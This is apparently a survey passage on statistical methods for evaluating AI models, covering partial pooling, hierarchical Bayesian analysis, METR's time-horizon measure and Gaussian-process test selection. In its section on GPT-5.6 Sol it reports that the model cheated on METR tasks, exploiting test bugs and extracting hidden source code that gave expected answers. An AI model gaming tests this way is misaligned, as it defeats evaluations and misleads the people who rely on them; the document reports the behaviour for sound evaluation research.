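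| Subject | Raw score | Weight on raw score (w) | Partially pooled estimate | Standard error after pooling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (5 questions) | 40% | 0.19 | 64% | 9.0 |
| Law (200 questions) | 40% | 0.90 | 43% | 3.1 |

Three wrong answers out of five are weak evidence that the model is unusually bad at chemistry, so most of the estimate comes from its record in other subjects. The law score barely changes. Over many subjects, shrinkage reduces the average squared error as long as τ is about right, but it biases the estimates for unusual subjects. If the model's true accuracy in chemistry were 40%, five questions would still give an estimate of 64% on average. This bias matters when the evaluator is looking for one exceptional strength or weakness, such as a dangerous skill in a single field.

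The analyst can estimate τ from the data when there are many groups, but two or three groups provide little information about it. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior, a probability distribution describing which values the analyst considers plausible before the test. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives every unknown quantity a prior, including τ, and uses the data to update them all together.

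For a single accuracy, a prior works like a set of imaginary earlier answers. The uniform prior behind Bowyer and colleagues' intervals adds one right and one wrong answer, so after S correct answers out of N the estimate is (S + 1) / (N + 2). *Don't Pass@𝑘* notes that this estimate ranks AI models in the same order as the plain average if they all answer the same number of questions. A stronger prior might add seven right answers and three wrong ones. For 2 correct out of 5, the uniform prior gives 43% and the stronger one 60%, but for 80 out of 200 they give 40% and 41%. The choice of prior therefore matters most in small evaluations, where evaluators also most want a statistical model's help.

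### NIST's comparison with plain averages

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. These were GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They compared three ways of calculating an estimate and its 95% interval. The first took a simple average over questions. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, also averaged scores but used repeated trials and a standard error suited to the chosen target. The third used a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM).

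On GPQA Diamond, the three methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the GLMM had the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the study compared only the two averaging methods, and the simple average had much wider intervals than the regression-free method. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed set of questions can therefore gain a lot of precision without a mixed model.

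Keller and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true generalised accuracy, and found that GLMMs can estimate it correctly with less uncertainty. Nobody knows the true value for the 22 real language models, so the narrow intervals on GPQA Diamond do not by themselves show that the GLMM is right. NIST adds the condition that the mixed model must be "well specified", meaning that its assumptions about the questions and answers fit the data reasonably well.

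The mixed models also estimated that chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions, which an average score would not show. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. Either different questions are hard for language models and for people, or some of the labels are wrong.

A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models' scores had less prediction noise but more data noise on the table task, so more questions would help relatively more on that task, and more runs would help relatively more on the logic task.

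### HiBayES and small evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, developed a hierarchical Bayesian framework and software package for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that it gives robust estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. A common rule of thumb for conventional tests is to have 20 to 30 observations in every group. According to a summary on the institute's website, UK AISI's *HiBayES*, solving a single agentic task often costs hundreds of dollars, so evaluators may not be able to afford that many observations. Partial pooling partly compensates for the missing data by using results from related groups.

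The paper demonstrates the framework on three large sets of results. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy as 47% on coding, with a 95% interval of 44% to 49%, and 84% on reasoning, with an interval of 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional error bars as much narrower and potentially misleading, but those bars show only one standard error to either side. Conventional 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as the Bayesian ones, because partial pooling makes hardly any difference with this many questions.

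The two approaches did disagree about overall performance. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate lay midway between the two domain scores. The estimands differ because the average weights every question equally and the hierarchical model weights every domain equally. An evaluator who wants to weight the domains equally can also average the two domain scores.

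HiBayES and ordinary t-tests showed similar differences between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The remaining example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, to study whether more reasoning effort improves results. On most tasks, the agents either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A binomial model doesn't fit such data well because it gives all attempts under the same conditions the same chance of success. A beta-binomial model, which lets that chance vary around its predicted value, predicted the results better. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

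Luettgau and colleagues describe the GAIA experiment as a low-data case because there were 10 repeats per task, but the estimates of reasoning effort drew on all 11,650 observations. None of the three examples shows how accurate the method is with fewer than 20 observations, measured against a known true value. The claim that it works with so little data rests on the general theory of partial pooling, which is sound but depends on suitable priors.

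The priors in the Claude example would be quite restrictive in a small evaluation. They imply that the log-odds of success in each domain typically differ from their common average by about 0.1, or 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. In the example, thousands of answers easily outweighed this assumption. If a domain had only ten answers and the spread stayed at 0.1, its own results would get about 2% of the weight in its estimate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before the analysis, which would help reveal this problem.

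Their rule for comparing two models is also risky when there is little data. If one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, they conclude that the models perform equally well. But a model that has answered only ten questions may have an interval so wide that it contains those of several clearly different models, which would only mean that the evaluator needs more data.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers more direct evidence about small numbers of attempts. It fits a hierarchical mixture of beta distributions to one AI system's success rates across tasks, partly to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Estimates from 5 trials per task stayed close to a reference based on 80 for every k. This supports pooling across tasks when a benchmark has many tasks but few attempts at each, but it doesn't establish that 20 observations in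 total are enough.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Nobody observes the horizon directly. METR estimates it with a formula much like IRT's:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

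Here t is the time a human takes on the task and h is the AI model's time horizon. The logarithm of h acts as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty. The slope β acts as discrimination, but it is set per AI model rather than per question. Because difficulty is measured in human time, the result has a natural unit, hours, which an ordinary IRT score lacks.

In an analysis from March, METR (2026) describes how it fits this curve. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts each task eight times. Large families get less weight per task. The length of task that a model completes with probability p is

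h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For h = 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes if β = 0.6 and 3 hours if β = 1. The slope therefore strongly affects the horizon at high reliability, and it also affects the estimate of h when the data run out near the top of the scale.

By early 2026, the task suite already had too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate an upper limit on its ability. The January version of the suite had 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of these tasks, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

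#### The March 2026 revision

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, and for a strong AI model a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less, although the models' answers had not changed.

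METR also tested how much other reasonable choices would matter. The oddest result came when it altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's performance, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

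Fitting other curve shapes lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which the model did very well. Errors in the human times also affect the estimates. METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of 3 of a task's estimated true length. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A rough correction for this lowered the Claude Opus 4.6 horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

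Most of these changes stayed within the published confidence intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the intervals already account for it.

Estimates of the time horizon's growth rate are more stable than estimates of its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while METR's correction for noise lowered them, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. The doubling time might also change if stronger programmers had attempted the harder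 tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the AI model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

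| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval for the standard method excludes both of the other estimates. It accounts for chance in which tasks were selected and how the attempts turned out, but not for the choice of scoring rule. More attempts would not resolve the disagreement, because the three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as success gives the AI model credit for defeating the test. Counting it as failure measures how often the model completes a task legitimately under these conditions, which may understate what it could do if it didn't cheat.

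Discarding the attempts assumes that they would otherwise have turned out like the remaining ones. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong AI model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

### Errors from the wrong statistical model

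A statistical model can give a precise but wrong answer if one of its assumptions is false. The choice of model can also affect how certain a result appears. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, using expert judgements of the individual points in each review. For the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, an analysis of paper-level averages gave a p-value of 0.046, while a mixed model of the individual points gave one below 0.001.

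The study attributes this to the mixed model's greater statistical power. That may be right, but the model's only random effect was a single value for each paper, which forced the gap between two reviewers, measured in log-odds, to be the same on every paper. If GPT-5.2 did relatively well on some papers and badly on others, the points within a paper would provide less independent evidence than the model implied, and the p-value would be too small.

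METR's curve also assumes, questionably, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

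Another objection is that a single ability number hides separate skills. Suppose one AI model correctly answers 90% of mathematics questions and 50% of history questions, and another does the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, they have the same average score and, if the questions are otherwise alike, about the same estimated ability. A one-ability model would then predict that they have about the same chance of answering each question correctly, even though their success rates differ by 40 percentage points in each subject.

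The time horizon has this limitation because its tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score. In November 2026, METR published broader results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, AI models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In METR's January 2026 post on the time horizon's limitations, one of the main authors warned that many people overstate its precision, and that it doesn't measure how long an AI can work independently.

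Statistical models can include more than one ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives each language model a separate ability on each benchmark. Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova went further in a Manifund funding proposal to infer a list of capabilities from patterns in the answers. For example, a school mathematics problem requires both understanding the text and doing the arithmetic correctly, and an AI model that lacks one of these capabilities should fail every question that requires it. Estimating more abilities requires more data, however, and the analyst still has to decide what each one represents.

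### Assumptions behind a plain average, and ways to check a model

A plain average has these problems too. Like a single ability score, it combines different skills into one number, and the weight of each skill depends on how many questions about it the benchmark happens to contain. The usual standard error assumes that the questions were drawn independently from a relevant population. Comparing averages also assumes that both AI models faced equally hard questions. With an explicit statistical model, other researchers can see, test and replace the assumptions.

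This reply is persuasive when questions form groups or AI models have answered different questions. It is weaker when two AI models have answered the same large set of questions, because the average then describes performance on that set with few assumptions. A mixed model would mainly help with generalising to other questions, where its results depend most on its extra assumptions.

Analysts can check a model by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing the results with the real ones. A binomial model of GAIA, for instance, would generate too few tasks that an agent always passes or always fails. Analysts can also plot predicted against actual success rates, or look for questions with implausible estimated difficulties, which may have wrong answer keys. HiBayES includes checks on whether the fitting algorithm has reached a stable answer. These checks are necessary, but passing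 them doesn't show that the model is right.

Cross-validation tests predictions on data that the analyst left out of the fit. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, because similar tasks in the fitting data would have made prediction too easy. The best version of its curve gave every AI model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and improved on it with their flexible curves.

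Accurate predictions on held-out tasks are not enough to determine the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models. Several of METR's curves predicted held-out results about equally well, but reasonable methods gave horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The methods agreed where the suite had many tasks and diverged near its upper end. Only more long tasks with reliable human times could show which curve is right in that range.

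## How a surrogate model predicts untested inputs and chooses the next test

To choose the next test, an evaluator needs predictions for inputs that nobody has tested. Ordinary item response models can predict results only on questions that other AI models have already answered. A Gaussian process can also predict results on entirely new inputs from their similarity to tested ones. Branke and colleagues describe Gaussian processes as the standard surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation.

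### The Gaussian process

Let f(x) be an AI system's failure rate on input x, meaning the share of runs that would fail if the evaluator could repeat the test without limit. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the function f in which the failure rates at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Before seeing any results, the evaluator specifies a Gaussian process prior by choosing two functions. The mean function m(x) is the expected failure rate at x. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the failure rates at x and x′, so k(x, x) is the variance of the failure rate at x.

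A test gives a noisy result

y = f(x) + ε,

where the noise ε has mean zero and variance v. If y is the share of failures in K runs, then v = f(x)(1 − f(x)) / K, which is at most 0.25/K.

After one test, at input A, the updated mean and variance at any input x are

μ(x) = m(x) + [k(x, A) / (k(A, A) + v)] × (y − m(A)),

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, A)² / (k(A, A) + v).

This updated distribution is the posterior. The term y − m(A) is the difference between the result and the prior expectation, and the fraction in square brackets determines how much of that difference carries over to x.

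Suppose the evaluator expects a failure rate of 0.2 at every input, with variance 0.04, and input A then fails in 6 of 10 runs. The observed rate is 0.4 above the expected rate, and its noise variance is at most 0.25/10 = 0.025. The estimate for A moves by a fraction 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.025) = 0.615 of that difference, so the posterior mean is 0.2 + 0.615 × 0.4 = 0.446. The variance falls to 0.04 − 0.04²/0.065 = 0.0154, a standard deviation of 0.124. This is the same shrinkage as in partial pooling.

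The evaluator has not tested input B, but B's failure rate has covariance 0.03 with A's. The fraction for B is 0.03/0.065 = 0.462, so B's mean rises to 0.385. Its variance falls to 0.04 − 0.03²/0.065 = 0.0262, a standard deviation of 0.162. The mean and variance for a third input C, unrelated to A, stay the same.

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 1 standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations |
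|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 0.446 | 0.124 | 0.570 | 0.694 |
| B (related to A) | 0.385 | 0.162 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| C (unrelated to A) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

With t tests, the formulas become

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + V)⁻¹ (y − m),

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + V)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y − m lists the differences between the results and their prior means, and k(x) lists the covariances between x and each tested input. K is the t × t matrix of covariances among the tested inputs, and V is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. The inverse matrix accounts for overlap between tests, so two tests of nearly identical inputs count for less than two tests of unrelated inputs.

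The variance formula does not include the results y, so the stated uncertainty depends only on which inputs the evaluator tested and how noisy those tests were. Even a result that contradicts the predictions does not increase that uncertainty unless the evaluator then changes the kernel.

### From text to numbers

A kernel for text needs numbers to compare. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, converts each text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The kernel can then use the distance d between two vectors. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

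k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)),

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length-scale, which controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The correlation of 0.75 between A and B corresponds to a distance of 0.76 length-scales. At two length-scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01.

The squared exponential kernel assumes that f is extremely smooth. The Matérn family of kernels has an extra parameter ν that allows rougher functions when it is small. With ν = 5/2, the formula is

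k(x, x′) = s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 d/ℓ).

Specialists at the seminar that Branke and colleagues report on recommended this version as a default. They also said that one sign of a beginner is using the squared exponential kernel without explaining why.

An evaluator can also estimate covariances directly from earlier results. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) used past readings from 46 temperature sensors in a building to calculate how the temperatures varied together. Huang and colleagues do the same with earlier AI models' scores on a benchmark's questions.

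Embeddings are a weaker basis for predictions because questions with similar meanings are not always similarly difficult. Adding the word "not" to a question may barely change its vector, yet an AI system may answer only one of the two versions correctly. Huang and colleagues tested unmodified embeddings on nine benchmarks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target model and a budget of 1% of the questions. On seven of the nine, the resulting estimates of the average were less accurate than those from random sampling. When the prior mean was a constant 0.5 instead of being based on other models' results, the same embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine. With so few tests, the prior mean can evidently matter more than the embeddings.

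Text is also harder to search. A search over numerical settings can move to any point in the space, but most points in an embedding space do not correspond to a readable sentence, so the evaluator usually has to score a fixed pool of candidate texts and pick the best.

### Rules for choosing the next test

Suppose the evaluator's benchmark has ten inputs, A to J. Inputs C to J are unrelated to A and B but have covariance 0.03 with one another. After the evaluator tests A, the best input to test next depends on the evaluator's aim.

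To find the worst case, the evaluator can use the upper confidence bound,

μ(x) + βσ(x),

and test the input with the highest value. The number β sets the balance between exploitation, which means testing inputs with high predicted failure rates, and exploration, which means testing uncertain ones. In the table above, A has the highest value at β = 1 and B at β = 2. The switch happens at β = 1.63, and the search would not turn to the unrelated inputs until β exceeded 4.8. With β = 0 the rule would consider only the mean, and Srinivas and colleagues warn that such a search tends to get stuck at a local maximum.

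Expected improvement is another rule for the worst case. It measures how far f(x) is likely to exceed a target c, usually the highest failure rate found so far, and counts any shortfall as zero. For a normal posterior,

EI(x) = (μ(x) − c) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − c) / σ(x),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. With c = 0.446, the highest posterior mean, the scores are 0.049 for A, 0.038 for B and 0.011 for each of the others.

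To estimate the average failure rate S, the evaluator can choose the input that most reduces the variance of S. Testing x reduces it by

Cov(S, f(x))² / (σ²(x) + v),

where Cov(S, f(x)) is the average posterior covariance between x and all the inputs in the benchmark. This rule favours inputs that are informative about many others. It would pass over a very uncertain input that was unrelated to the rest, which a rule based only on σ(x) would choose first. Like the posterior variance, the reduction does not depend on the results, so the evaluator can plan a whole batch of tests in advance.

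Huang and colleagues use a level-set rule to map the failure region, which is the set of inputs with f(x) ≥ λ. Among the inputs whose upper confidence bound reaches λ, the rule selects the most uncertain one to test next. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, only A and B qualify, and the rule selects B because it is more uncertain. With β = 2, all ten inputs qualify, and the rule selects one of C to J instead.

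| Aim | Rule | Score of input x | Next test in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Upper confidence bound | μ(x) + βσ(x) | A if β = 1, B if β = 2 |
| Worst case | Expected improvement | Expected excess of f(x) over the target | A |
| Average | Variance reduction | Cov(S, f(x))² / (σ²(x) + v) | Any of C to J |
| Failure region | Level-set rule (λ = 0.5, β = 1) | σ²(x) if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ, otherwise 0 | B |

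The best balance also depends on the remaining budget. In an informal poll at the seminar, Branke and colleagues' working group on acquisition functions overwhelmingly agreed that a search should favour uncertain inputs more when many tests remain, because later tests can follow up a lucky find. The evaluator can adjust β to suit the remaining budget, but the simplest form of expected improvement has no parameter to adjust.

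### Why a search for the worst case estimates the average badly

In the ten-input example, the standard deviation of the average S is 14.4 percentage points after the first test. Another ten runs on A or B would reduce it only to 14.3 points. Ten runs on C would reduce it to 10.5 points, because results on C also help predict seven other inputs that the evaluator knows little about. An evaluator searching for the worst case would keep testing A and B, because their predicted failure rates are higher.

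The raw results of such a search also give a biased estimate of the average. The only observed failure rate so far is 60%, but the posterior mean of S is (0.446 + 0.385 + 8 × 0.2) / 10, or 24%. The surrogate corrects for the choice of inputs, but this correction is only as good as its prior. Eight of the ten values in the sum are still the evaluator's initial guess.

### Noise, repeats and new inputs

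When results are noisy, the highest observed result is usually partly luck. The posterior mean allows for this. For A, it is 0.446, compared with the observed 0.6. Branke and colleagues therefore recommend returning the tested input with the best predicted value instead of the one with the best observed result.

The same problem affects the choice of the next test. If the evaluator used the observed 0.6 as the target for expected improvement, B would score slightly higher than A (0.0069 against 0.0064), but A scores higher with the target of 0.446. A variant called noisy expected improvement averages over plausible values of the target. *Bolt* (Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on language-model tasks and found this variant among the strongest for choosing training settings and mixtures of training data.

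Noise also differs between inputs. With ten runs, the noise variance is 0.025 at a failure rate of 50% but only 0.002 at 2%. The posterior formula can use a different noise variance for each test, but the evaluator has to know or estimate these variances. Chew and colleagues tested varying noise levels in a search for the best mixture of training data. Compared with using a constant noise level, the search did better when given the true level at every point, but only marginally better when the levels had to be estimated. Branke and colleagues note that modelling such noise usually requires more data.

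A limited budget has to cover both repeats and new inputs. In the worked example, another ten runs would change the standard deviations as follows:

| Next step | Standard deviation for A (points) | Standard deviation for B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No further tests | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| Ten more runs on A | 9.8 | 15.1 |
| Ten runs on B | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Unlimited runs on A | 0 | 13.2 |

Ten runs on B reduce A's standard deviation by 1.1 points, compared with 2.6 from repeating A. But they reduce B's standard deviation by 4.9 points, compared with 1.1 from repeating A. No number of repeats on A could bring B's standard deviation below 13.2 points. New inputs are therefore usually better early in a search. Repeats become worthwhile once a few candidates remain and the noise is larger than the differences between them.

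The upper confidence bound handles this trade-off without a separate rule, provided that tested inputs stay in the pool. At β = 1 it chooses A again, but only because the noise term leaves some uncertainty about A. If the evaluator set v = 0, the surrogate would treat A's failure rate as exactly 0.6, and repeating A would add no information. B would then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so any β above 0.76 would lead to testing B, even if A's six failures were mostly bad luck.

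### Gaussian noise and pass/fail results

A Gaussian process assumes normal noise, but a single run can only pass or fail. The average of many runs is roughly normal when the failure rate is near 50%, so the assumption causes little error for input A. It causes much more when failures are rare. An input with a 1% failure rate has a 90% chance of passing all ten runs. A perfect score gives an estimated noise variance of zero, so the surrogate would treat the input as perfectly safe. Using the upper limit of 0.025 avoids this error, but that is about 25 times the true noise variance for such an input, so the surrogate learns less from the test than it should.

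The normal distribution also extends below 0% and above 100%. For the untested input C, the 95% interval runs from −19% to 59%. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the impossible values but does not give the right probabilities.

A Gaussian process classifier avoids both problems by placing the Gaussian process on an unrestricted quantity, such as the log-odds of failure, and converting it into a probability. Its posterior has no exact formula, so the evaluator has to approximate it. Huang and colleagues chose normal noise to avoid this approximation, but they also tried a classifier. The classifier's estimates of the average were off by 16.5 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, and by 5.2 points on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems. Their Gaussian surrogate with a tuned text encoder was off by 2.2 and 1.7 points in the same setting. They say they would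 need to investigate the classifier further before drawing firm conclusions. Its poor results may reflect the approximation or the training instead of the idea itself.

### What theory guarantees

The best-known guarantees limit the regret of GP-UCB, the search that always tests the input with the highest upper confidence bound. The regret of the t-th test is f(x*) − f(x_t), the failure rate of the worst input x* minus that of the tested input x_t. The cumulative regret R_T is the sum of these regrets over T tests. A search is called "no-regret" if its average regret R_T / T shrinks to zero as T grows.

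Srinivas and colleagues proved the first bounds of this kind for common kernels. For n inputs, their argument has three main steps:

1. They choose β_t large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f(x) stays within β_t standard deviations of its predicted mean throughout the search. The value β_t² = 2 log(n t² π² / (6δ)) is sufficient.
2. The search picks the input with the highest upper bound, which must be at least f(x*). The chosen input's failure rate is at most 2β_t standard deviations below its own upper bound, so the regret of that test is at most 2β_tσ(x_t), where σ(x_t) is the standard deviation just before the test.
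3. Each test of an uncertain input provides information about f, and a smooth function has only so much to reveal. The standard deviations of the chosen inputs therefore cannot stay large for long.

If no prior variance exceeds 1 and the noise variance is a constant v, the result is

R_T ≤ β_T √(C T γ_T), with C = 8 / log(1 + 1/v).

The maximum information gain, γ_T, is the most information that any T tests could give about f. For a particular set of tests, the information is ½ log det(I + K/v), where K is again the matrix of covariances between them. With the prior and noise of the worked example, 100 tests of the same input give 2.5 units of information, and 100 tests of unrelated inputs give 48. If all the inputs are unrelated, γ_T grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average regret never shrinks. So the guarantee is useful only when results on some inputs are informative about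 others.

The bound describes how regret changes with more tests, but it is little guide to the size of regret in a short search. With 500 inputs, δ = 0.1, 100 tests and an information gain of 10, and with the worked example rescaled so that its prior variance is 1, the bound allows an average regret of 1.1 per test in the original units, although no failure rate can exceed 1. The recommended β is also cautious, rising from 4.2 on the first test to 6.0 on the hundredth. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in simulations after dividing β² by 5, which would give values of about 1.9 to 2.7 here. According to the tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), β must be large enough to ensure exploration, but not so large that the search neglects promising inputs.

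Noise slows the search considerably. *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* (de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi, 2012) showed that a related algorithm's regret falls exponentially when tests have no noise. With noise, regret falls approximately as 1/√t, where t is the number of tests, which is the same rate at which a standard error shrinks.

#### Two kinds of assumption

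The first kind of guarantee assumes that f is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the evaluator uses as a prior. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) strengthens the older result under this assumption. GP-UCB gradually concentrates its tests around the maximum, where they gain less information than the theoretical limit γ_T. Its cumulative regret therefore grows only about as fast as √T, if the function is smooth enough. For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, this requires 2ν + d ≤ ν², which the popular choice ν = 5/2 satisfies only when d = 1.

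The second kind treats f as a fixed but unknown function whose complexity, as measured by the kernel, is below some limit. It suits AI testing better in one respect, because Srinivas and colleagues' theorem for it allows any bounded noise that averages zero, including the noise in pass/fail results. But the theorem requires the surrogate's noise variance to be set to the square of the largest possible error. For single pass/fail runs, that value is 1, which is four times the largest true variance.

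Fixed functions also need wider confidence intervals. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, explain that this is because an adaptive search chooses inputs that depend on the noise in earlier results. The required number of standard deviations depends on the logarithm of the number of inputs when they are chosen in advance, and also grows with the square root of the information gain when they are chosen adaptively. As a result, the known bounds for ordinary GP-UCB are worse than the best possible in this setting.

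Their remedy, published in October 2026, splits each result y into two values, y + ξ and y − ξ, where ξ is a random number drawn with the same variance as the noise. If the noise is normal with known variance, the two values have independent errors, each with twice the original variance. The search uses the first set of values to choose inputs and the second to compute confidence intervals and recommend an input. The method achieves nearly the best possible regret, but the proof relies on normal noise and does not cover single pass/fail runs.

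#### Consistency

A search is consistent if it finds the true worst case given unlimited tests. A no-regret search is consistent in one sense, since the worst input it has tested is at least as bad as the average input it has tested. However, because of noise, the evaluator can't be certain which tested input was the worst.

With a fixed pool of inputs, a search can recover from even a poor kernel if it keeps retesting every input, because the results eventually outweigh the prior. The increasing β_t in the theory ensures this retesting. With a constant β, an input that happened to pass its first few runs might never be tested again. The guarantee is also of little practical use when the budget is small compared with the number of possible inputs, as it nearly always is for prompts. *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) studies this case, in which finding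 the global maximum is impossible, and derives limits on how far short of it a search will fall.

### When the assumptions fail

#### An unsuitable kernel

Suppose A and B are unrelated, but the kernel gives them a covariance of 0.03. The surrogate then predicts a failure rate of 0.385 for B with a standard deviation of 0.162, when both should be 0.2. If β = 2, the search wastes its next test on B. The surrogate's 95% interval for B, from 0.07 to 0.70, contains the true value only 74% of the time.

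The opposite mistake, treating A and B as unrelated when they are related, is less dangerous. The surrogate misses useful evidence, so the search is less efficient and the stated uncertainty about B is larger than necessary, though not misleading on average. Similarly, a length-scale that is too short makes the search more like random testing, which is less dangerous than the unjustified confidence produced by one that is too long.

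#### Sudden changes

A smooth kernel rules out large differences in failure rate between neighbouring inputs. Suppose an AI system never fails on one prompt but always fails on a very similar prompt that contains a particular phrase. If the kernel gives the two a correlation of 0.95 and the evaluator has tested the first many times, the surrogate predicts a failure rate of 1% for the second, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The true rate of 100% is 16 standard deviations higher. The search would avoid the second prompt, and the surrogate's prediction would not show that it might be dangerous.

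The theory also excludes such functions. Srinivas and colleagues' result for functions drawn from a prior over a continuous space requires a kernel that produces smooth functions, and they conjecture that the result fails for the roughest common Matérn kernel, ν = 1/2. Branke and colleagues suggest using models built from decision trees when a function behaves differently in different regions. These models handle abrupt changes more easily, but they tend to overfit and can be too simple when there are few data.

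#### Too many dimensions

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. For random points with independent normal coordinates, the squared distance between two points has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d), which is 100% in two dimensions and 5% in 768. If an evaluator chose the length-scale so that a typical pair had a correlation of 0.5, about 95% of pairs in 768 dimensions would have correlations between 0.47 and 0.54, compared with 0.08 to 0.98 in two dimensions. When all the correlations are nearly the same, the predictions and uncertainties for untested inputs are nearly the same too, so the acquisition function barely distinguishes between those inputs.

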